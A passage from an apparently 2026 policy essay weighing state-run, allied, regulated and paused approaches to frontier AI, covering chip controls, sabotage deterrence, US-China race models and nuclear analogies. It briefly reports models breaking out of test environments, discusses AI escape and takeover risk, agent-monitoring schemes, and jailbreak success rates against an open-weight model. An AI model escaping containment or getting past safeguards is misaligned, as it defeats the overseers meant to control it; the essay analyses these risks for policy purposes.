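2. An International AI Agency. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would set safety standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits.
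3. A Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to export large numbers of the best AI chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.
4. An allied public-private partnership. The United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly build frontier models.

The state would enforce its rules mainly by controlling access to chips. Developers need a steady supply of new chips, and the companies that control production are in the United States and a few allied countries. Auditors could also look for secret training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. If a chip did not respond in time, it might be busy with an undeclared run.

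Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allied governments share the cost. The US government would probably make the final decisions, but companies could still profit and allies could withdraw. The partners would first build one computing cluster and train one model. If that worked, they would build larger ones and eventually absorb other frontier projects by getting first, or even exclusive, access to the best chips. The companies would still have private owners but would no longer compete at the frontier, which would make the partnership closer to a state-run project than to regulation.

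Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. The national project comes first only on security, and the private one only on feasibility. If all seven counted equally, the private and national projects would tie for last. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and they leave out private companies working under the domestic regulation that Belfield proposes.

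Belfield's argument about cost has weakened since 2024. He thought frontier AI might become too expensive for almost every company, but Anthropic has since made spending commitments on the scale he had in mind. The case for an allied project now depends more on legitimacy and safety than on cost. Belfield also admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

Amodei also wants democracies to share chips, keep them from adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. But each country in his coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs.

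### Captured regulators, slow rules and political misuse

Thierer warns that regulators may come to serve the companies they supervise. The FAA, whose methods Amodei and *Certified Safe* propose copying, let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI regulator might depend even more on AI companies, because they employ most of the leading experts.

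The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by licensing only verifiers that show they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But developers would choose their own verifiers, and few companies are large enough to need one, so losing a single client could be very expensive for a verifier.

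American banking shows the danger of letting companies choose who supervises them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator that was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the regulator. A government could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers to AI companies and paying the verifiers from a levy on the industry.

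AI companies do not always lobby together, which may make regulatory capture harder. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that they disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal for independent risk assessments every four months. The FRONTIER Act would probably block that proposal, because it stops states from adding their own auditing rules for frontier AI.

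Regulation may also be too slow. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the main rules and gives large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks. Amodei says Anthropic has had this problem even with its own voluntary policies. He warns that a company with a fixed list of requirements can spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, and miss some of the biggest risks.

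One reply is that the law can set broad goals and let regulators update the methods. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review the rules for safety frameworks every year and to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. But they can raise, not lower, the computing threshold above which the law applies. As developers learn to do more with the same computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

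Rules that are easy to adapt are also easier to abuse, because officials who can decide what counts as safe could punish a company for its politics, as Patel and Ball fear. The FRONTIER Act would limit this danger by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still give a different reason and use export controls, as they did against Fable 5.

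Even an order under the new law could do a lot of damage before a court overturned it. A provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the government kept Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic's draft avoids this by making the government go to court first, but that could take too long if someone were already using a model to build a biological weapon. A compromise would let the government stop a model immediately but require it to convince a judge within a few days.

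None of these procedures would do much to limit the government's own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Amodei proposes separate laws to limit that use, including ones that would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis.

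## The case for stopping both, and the response of rival states

Supporters of a state-run project, of competing companies and of regulated companies all expect somebody to keep building more capable AI. People who favour a halt draw a different lesson from weapons. In 1972 governments agreed a treaty that forbids any member to develop or produce biological weapons, rather than deciding whether the army or a drug company should make them.

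Barnett and Scher cite that treaty as a precedent, along with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They admit that neither is a close match. Technologies that countries have given up often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful to businesses and armies before developers would have to stop. The treaty on biological weapons is also a warning, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it.

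### Aguirre's limits on computing power

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects to AI that combines three abilities: high intelligence, the generality to work on almost anything, and the autonomy to act without supervision. He would allow AI that lacks any one of them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a brilliant general assistant that only answers questions is not autonomous. He calls such systems tools and expects them to deliver the medical and scientific benefits people want from AI.

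He would enforce the limit mainly by restricting computing power. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips. One company manufactures the vast majority of these chips, and only one other makes the machines that etch them. Governments would set hard caps on how much computing can be used to train a model and on how fast the model may run afterwards.

The chips could help enforce these caps, because manufacturers can build in features like those that lock a stolen phone. A chip could be made to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could require a new licence after a set number of calculations, so that regulators could switch a model off by withholding the licence. Its response time could also show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a message quickly enough must be near the sender.

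Caps alone might still allow dangerous systems, so Aguirre also proposes legal liability. Developers of a system with all three properties would pay for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and individuals could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this by limiting any one of those properties. Aguirre also wants safety regulation that gets stricter as systems become more dangerous, but he expects liability law to work sooner.

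The caps would need constant revision. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If frontier AI followed the same trend, governments would have to lower a cap about a hundredfold in five years to keep stopping the same systems. The cap would then cover far more computers and owners. Aguirre accepts that a limit on computing might eventually stop being useful.

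He also concedes that, within one country, his scheme looks a lot like nationalising computing power. He prefers this to a merger between the government and the leading AI companies, because officials would control how people use the chips but would not own the most powerful software. People who favour a halt because they distrust the state would still be relying on it heavily. The US government would have to stop some of the country's richest companies, and the Chinese government would have to do the same.

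### An off switch before a halt

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if they later decide to. They do not expect governments to stop frontier AI immediately. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control could still support an Off Switch, since governments could use the same powers against terrorists.

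A halt might have three stages. It could begin with an emergency, such as an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's computers and tries to gain power. Once governments had contained the emergency, they would pause AI development for months or years while they negotiated and set up monitoring. A longer moratorium would then last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

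Whether the United States could pause before China does depends on the size of its lead. A large lead would let it pause alone and use the time to negotiate, and the sacrifice would show that it took the danger seriously. If the lead were small, the two countries would have to pause together. Chinese models are only a few months behind, so an American pause would leave little time to negotiate.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall every copy, so the switch also has to exist before anyone publishes a model dangerous enough to need it.

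An authority that could shut down any large data centre in the world would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Barnett and Scher reply that a treaty with the same duties for every country is harder to abuse than the power the United States would have if it won the race and could dictate terms. This is plausible, though they do not rate the risk of abuse as low. They also describe a halt as "not a complete strategy". Ending a halt would be difficult, because companies and armed forces would press to resume development long before researchers agreed that it was safe.

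### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the premises of people who want a race to argue against one. They ask what else would follow if Aschenbrenner's reasons for a state-run project were correct, and they take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and defeat nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear-armed rival could otherwise still threaten to retaliate. The case also assumes that governments understand all this, act rationally and care above all about survival, because otherwise they would have no strong motive to race.

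But these assumptions also give rivals a reason to attack. If Chinese leaders believe that an American project will soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they have as much reason to stop it as Americans have to finish it. They might attack data centres or chip factories, betting that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response. They could instead keep up by stealing the research, but security tight enough to prevent theft would make an attack more tempting.

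Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this danger:

- Chinese leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then there would be no Chinese project to race against.
- The United States might hide its project. But a project this size needs data centres and power supplies that foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice.
- Chinese leaders might expect to win. But they would expect this only in a close race, and then the United States would have no lead to spend on caution.

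Even if the project survived all this, it could still endanger the United States. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat America's own if it escaped control. It would probably have improved very fast, since rivals would otherwise have caught up, so its builders would have had little time to develop ways of controlling it. If they did keep control, a few people would command something stronger than the rest of the American state. That would make a coup far more likely to succeed, and a coup could end the democracy the project was meant to protect from China.

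Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, but it is less persuasive to people who reject his premises. If AI gives the leading country a large but not overwhelming advantage, leading could be worthwhile without driving China to risk a war. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so their argument does not rule out a Pentagon that buys better AI from private companies each year.

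### Whether two rivals could both hold back

Katzke and Futerman think a race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative scores, applied to the two countries, are as follows.

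| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than 1/9. With these scores, holding back could still be the better choice for the United States even if it thought China would probably cheat.

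The result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score were 9 instead of 2, holding back would be the better choice for the United States only if it thought China was more likely than not to hold back too. Above 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low score because they think a lone racer still risks war, loss of control and tyranny. An official who thought those risks were small would choose a higher score, so the mathematics alone cannot settle the dispute.

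Another of their examples shows how fear could lead a careful government to build superintelligence. In it, American officials think there is a 10% chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence if they built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. To change their minds, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

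In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, are less hopeful about the present. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think losing control would be bad enough. But the temptation to race is greatest when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners could then decide who wins. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing to catch up. Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a moratorium today, though they expect more as alarm about AI grows. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. Respondents were not asked whether they would still want to wait if China went ahead.

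An agreement would also need inspection, and countries find it hard to let rivals check for forbidden weapons without revealing other military secrets. Inspection works best when a technology is easy to tell apart from civilian ones and separate from the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, partly because satellites could see its enormous data centres. Their argument was more convincing in 2024, before Anthropic committed so much money to computing that some of the largest data centres will serve ordinary customers. Satellite images can show where such a building is but not what kind of model is being trained inside, so inspectors would also need something like Aguirre's chip controls.

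### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of sabotage could restrain governments that do not trust each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They predict that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into total dominance. Since every government knows this, none could safely try for such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

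The sabotage could start with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres and power plants. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded. The clearest trigger would be a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human researchers.

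In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, David Abecassis doubts that foreign spies could identify that moment. AI already helps researchers build AI, and its share of the work grows gradually. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. Sabotage might also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected just 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly.

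Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also count delay as a success, because a country that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had objected that a threatened country would have little reason to stop voluntarily, since it would lose its project whether it stopped or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government which pressed on would reveal its hostile intentions, and that others could then consider stronger measures. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because deterrence would already have failed by then.

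Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a probability for each:

1. China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can find every step likely and still expect the whole prediction to fail. The remaining 75% includes very different outcomes, such as the one where only the third claim is wrong, so China attacks and the United States refuses to back down.

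In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that leaders would attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

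A state-run project could make such a confrontation more dangerous. Aschenbrenner wants a site guarded heavily enough to keep Chinese agents out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same three authors, warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer deterrence to a race should leave American data centres somewhat vulnerable and build them far from cities. This contradicts Aschenbrenner's advice, and weaker security might also let China steal model weights. Barnett and Scher rate a world of mutual sabotage as less likely than a national project to end in loss of control, but equally likely to end in war.

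### How China might respond to a US project

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the best reason to expect a single project to make the race less intense. If Western AI developers pooled their chips, they might increase their lead over China and, as Aschenbrenner hopes, use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

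Forethought then gives several reasons why the lead might not grow. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. The American project could also become slow and bureaucratic, and would lose the new ideas that come from competition. Even if the lead did grow, politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it hard to order a pause.

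Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China. It also thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but says both judgements are very uncertain. It would reconsider if China turned out to have too few chips to speed up much, or if the United States managed the merger unusually well.

An American project could provoke China into racing only if China isn't racing already. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let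 Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But this is one company's plan, and Delaney reports that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the US government committed trillions of dollars to building it, however, that might persuade some of the sceptics that they were wrong.

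The Chinese government could change course without buying any companies, because it already steers private developers in the ways the Cairo Review described. For example, it could use its control over computing power to give one favoured company the chips that several now share. This would achieve much of what a state-run project would, while leaving the private owners and engineers in place. China might therefore match an American merger faster than the United States could complete one, because the United States would have to settle questions of compensation and competition law.

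Rendall and colleagues recommend cooperation that does not require a full treaty. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. For the same reason, a country that learned how to control superintelligence would want its rivals to know. Competing private companies can publish such methods today, but in a secret state project, officials would have to decide which ones were safe to release.

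### Evidence that a US project speeds China up

The United States has not started a state-run AI project, so nobody can yet observe how China would react to one. The closest test so far came in November 2024, when the US-China Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. Almost two years later, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear Chinese race to superintelligence, but China had only a recommendation to respond to.

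If the United States did merge its AI developers, several changes in China would suggest that the merger had accelerated its work:

- The government moves scarce chips from several companies to one laboratory. Analysts who watched only for nationalisation would miss this.
- Official plans and budgets name AGI or superintelligence as a goal, instead of concentrating on wider use of AI.
- Leading Chinese developers stop publishing their model weights and research, and the government restricts their engineers' travel.
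- Chinese spies make more attempts to steal American models, or China puts more military pressure on Taiwan.

China might also speed up because of new export controls or an impressive American model, so analysts would need to see a break from the earlier trend soon after the merger. The case that the merger was the cause would be stronger if Chinese officials gave the American project as their reason in private, with no audience to impress.

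Even good evidence of acceleration would not show that the merger had failed. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and merging its companies brings superintelligence forward by four months. If China speeds up by two months in response, the American lead grows to eight, but if China speeds up by five, the lead shrinks to five and everyone has less time to make the technology safe. Supporters of a merger therefore need to show that it would accelerate American work more than Chinese work, and that the United States would use the extra lead to slow down.

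Most of this evidence would arrive after the merger, which would then be hard to reverse. A smaller step, such as moving one company's most capable model to a guarded government site, would let analysts look for the same signs earlier. A strong Chinese response to that step would be a clear warning, but a calm one would be only weak reassurance, because China might react more to a full merger.

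## Is advanced AI enough like a nuclear weapon?

People who compare AI to the atomic bomb draw different conclusions. Aschenbrenner wants a state-run project. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China but leave AI companies privately owned. Depending on which features AI and the bomb share, the comparison might justify state ownership, control of inputs such as uranium or chips, control of particular uses, or none of these.

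### A privately built bomb

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026) of the venture capital firm a16z offers a thought experiment about ownership in which President Truman, in mid-1945, faces an invasion of Japan with projected casualties in the millions. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who in reality ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, instead heads the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that sells fast food and weapons and has two bombs ready. Truman wants to buy them, but the board won't allow their use on cities. It offers a demonstration over an uninhabited area, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near people. McBombalds would keep its own arsenal and could disable the switch.

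Torenberg admits the right response isn't obvious, but he thinks anyone who objects to the government taking control must explain why somebody else deserves that power. His firm has backed both OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril, which could gain if the Pentagon avoids suppliers that set conditions.

The story is about command more than ownership. If McBombalds sold its bombs without conditions, Truman would not need to seize the company. The story also depends on having only one seller and a product with only one use, whereas AI has more than one of each.

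### Destructive power

No AI system has yet done anything comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima, which killed tens of thousands of people in a day. The clearest evidence of danger in 2026 concerns hacking. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with published weights, on the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developer had published some security fixes but had not yet sent them to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. Users could have lost their files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious page.

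An attack like this could do enormous financial damage, and one on a hospital could kill people. AI's use in biology could make it more like a nuclear weapon. In Noahpinion, Smith imagines an angry teenager who gets past a model's safeguards and tells an AI agent to design a lethal virus and have a laboratory make it. Such a virus could kill more people than any nuclear weapon. Smith was describing what might happen within a few years, and the plan would work only if a laboratory were willing to fill the order. A law requiring laboratories to screen orders could block it, whoever owned the model.

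Great destructive power is a good reason to limit who can use a technology, but a good reason for a state monopoly only if nobody outside the state has a legitimate use for that technology, as with nuclear bombs.

### Civilian uses

Patel objects to the comparison mainly because a bomb does one thing. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he compares AI to industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. Industrialisation also led to aerial bombing, chemical weapons and the atomic bomb. Free societies restricted those weapons without giving the government the right to requisition any factory or destroy any manufacturer that disobeyed. On that precedent, he proposes banning only specific destructive uses of AI.

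But governments have also directed private industry during emergencies. In 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars so that the factories could make weapons. The companies stayed in private hands and went back to making cars after the war. This is close to what Aschenbrenner expects for AI, so Patel's comparison doesn't rule out temporary state direction.

Aschenbrenner replies in Situational Awareness that "nuclear technology was dual-use too". The government produced the first chain reaction and kept the weapons for itself, but private companies later built nuclear power stations. But governments can separate the two uses of uranium, because most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. An AI model that finds flaws in a bank's software for its engineers can find the same flaws for a thief. A government therefore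 can't release the model for civilian use and keep its use as a weapon to itself, unless it trusts safeguards like those on Fable 5.

Aircraft are a slightly better comparison, because the same companies make military and civilian ones. Aschenbrenner notes that Boeing's B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. The government keeps bombers for itself and certifies airliners for civilian use. But an inspector can easily tell a bomber from an airliner, and it is harder to tell military AI from civilian AI.

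Smith compares AI agents to cars. A driver could kill a crowd with a car, but the public may own cars because banning them would devastate the economy. He expects agents to become more dangerous than tanks, but thinks that keeping them from the public would sacrifice huge productivity gains. He suspects that governments leave agents alone mainly because nobody has yet used one to commit a massacre, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before 11 September 2001.

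If Smith is right, the obvious remedy is to license or monitor users. A state laboratory that built agents for the army would do nothing about the agents the public already has. The wide range of civilian uses is therefore a reason to control uses and argues against making the state the only user.

### Uranium and chips

Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the material needed to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's working figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. Supporters of export controls hope that controlling advanced chips can limit the spread of AI in the same way.

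Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison. He told Stanford students that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, whereas he recommends atomic bombs to nobody. "That analogy is stupid," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. But the amount and quality of the material matter in both cases. Ordinary granite contains uranium without causing concern, and a frontier developer needs a data centre full of specialised chips.

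Huang made a better argument in an April 2026 interview with Patel. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China already has in abundance. He argued that Chinese developers can link many older chips because energy is plentiful there, and that clever algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Patel, who was playing devil's advocate and said he was undecided about selling chips to China, cited estimates that China can make only a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. He added that chips also determine how many copies of a model can run at once, and that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

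According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But Chinese developers have matched American hacking models within months. A country needs fissile material to build even one bomb, whereas a country with fewer chips can apparently still build a similar AI model a little later, though it can run fewer copies. Controlling chips is still worthwhile if a delay of months matters, and the government can do it without owning any AI company.

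Both sides also have money at stake. Huang complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025). Amodei, who compared chip sales to arming North Korea, runs a company that competes with the Chinese developers who want the chips.

### Copies and competitors

Someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb, whereas a copied model is ready to use. Users of an open model can also remove its safeguards. The time open models take to catch up with the best private ones is therefore a rough measure of how long any monopoly would last.

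In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*; from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; and from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

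| Date | Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

The newest hacking result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. By comparison, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949.

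These figures support Patel's second objection, that the government has other suppliers. He counts about half a dozen competitors to Anthropic, so the Pentagon could sign a voluntary contract with one of them and had little need to override Anthropic's property rights. The figures also weaken the case for a takeover meant to keep others from getting dangerous abilities, because the best open model comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that the US government can't nationalise.

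Raschka's figures may understate the American lead. He points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If AI research speeds up, the gap in ability could also grow while the gap in months stays the same. In March, Ball and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected the American companies to pull further ahead because they have more chips, data and talent, according to Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. Raschka's figures do not show this so far. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out, and its later K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

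A secret state project might also slow its followers down. Developers can train a model partly on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, but only if they have access to the better model. The gaps in the table come from a market where the leading companies sell access to nearly everyone, so those gaps can't show how quickly others would catch up with a hidden model.

Cryptography shows how hard it is to control something that people can copy. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. MIT Press printed the code of one program as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. A frontier model is easier to control than an encryption program because running the model at scale takes a data centre. The ease of copying models is therefore a reason to control chips and to test a model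 before its developer publishes the weights. State ownership of American companies would do little to control copies that are already public.

### Defence and deterrence

No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate. That is a poor defence against hackers, who may be anonymous and have no territory to threaten. But people can fix software before anyone attacks it.

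Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders for this reason. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Their head start lasted less than six months, because GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself. The paper, which Anthropic published, also reports that simple techniques that failed against Claude got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in making a cheap rival look dangerous, but others worry about such models too. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

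In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies as believing, by June, that nobody could keep these abilities from malicious users any longer. The agencies urged organisations to prepare. The Firefox experiment shows that this can be difficult, because publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the update.

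A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy while the army keeps it locked away, but defenders can only use a hacking model to fix their software if they have access to it. This is a reason to give them access first, and most of them work for private organisations. Models with dangerous biological capabilities may need tighter limits, because making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than sending out a software update.

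### Acting without orders

In the summer of 2026, several developers' models broke out of their test environments, which a nuclear bomb cannot do. Nvidia's Jensen Huang nevertheless said in October that AI agents can be contained and that the technology is "completely in our control" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*). In his interview with Patel, Huang called it "kind of insane" to let an agent run with nobody watching it, and predicted that thousands of other agents would keep each one safe. This plan works only if the monitoring agents are more reliable than the agent they watch. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in it, because it sells the chips that so many agents would need.

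Biology is the best comparison here, because a virus can escape from a laboratory and spread without anyone intending it. American laboratories that keep the most dangerous germs and toxins must register with the federal government, have their staff vetted and accept inspections. These rules apply to companies, universities and government laboratories. Similar rules for AI would cover containment during training and bind a state-run project as well as a private company.

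A model's ability to act by itself is therefore a reason to control how developers build and test it, but not a reason for the state to own it. Smith's warning that the head of an AI company could become "the Emperor of Earth" applies only if superintelligence does not become fully autonomous. A president would have no more control over a fully autonomous system than a chief executive would.

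## Does competition make companies less careful?

Supporters of a state-run project often blame the AI industry's lapses on a race to the bottom. Researchers have modelled this claim mathematically to show when rivals have a reason to cut corners and how much a merger would help. The models can't show how real companies behave under pressure, but the events of 2026 provide some evidence.

### A race between teams

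*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

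A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which can let a weak team win when μ is small but helps much less when μ is large.

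The outcome also depends on what the teams know about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues consider three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. AI companies publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they are probably closest to the third case.

Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of building a working AI. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can
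 choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1, before the second team gains by overtaking it. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

With *N* teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(*N* + 1). If μ is no greater than *e*, the leader's safety never reaches the maximum, so the average risk of disaster is

1 − μ / (*e*(*N* + 1)).

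Having more teams raises the risk because it makes a close race more likely. Enmity between teams also raises it, because a team that hates losing will take more chances to avoid it.

### Five companies or two national projects

The formula can compare today's industry with a pair of state-run projects. In this illustration, whose numbers are not from the paper, μ is 0.5. If five companies compete with a moderate enmity of 0.5, then *e*(*N* + 1) is 3 and the risk is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. If two governments merge the companies into two national projects, and each would regard the other's victory as a catastrophe, *e* rises to 1. With only two competitors, *e*(*N* + 1) is still 3, so the risk stays at 0.83.

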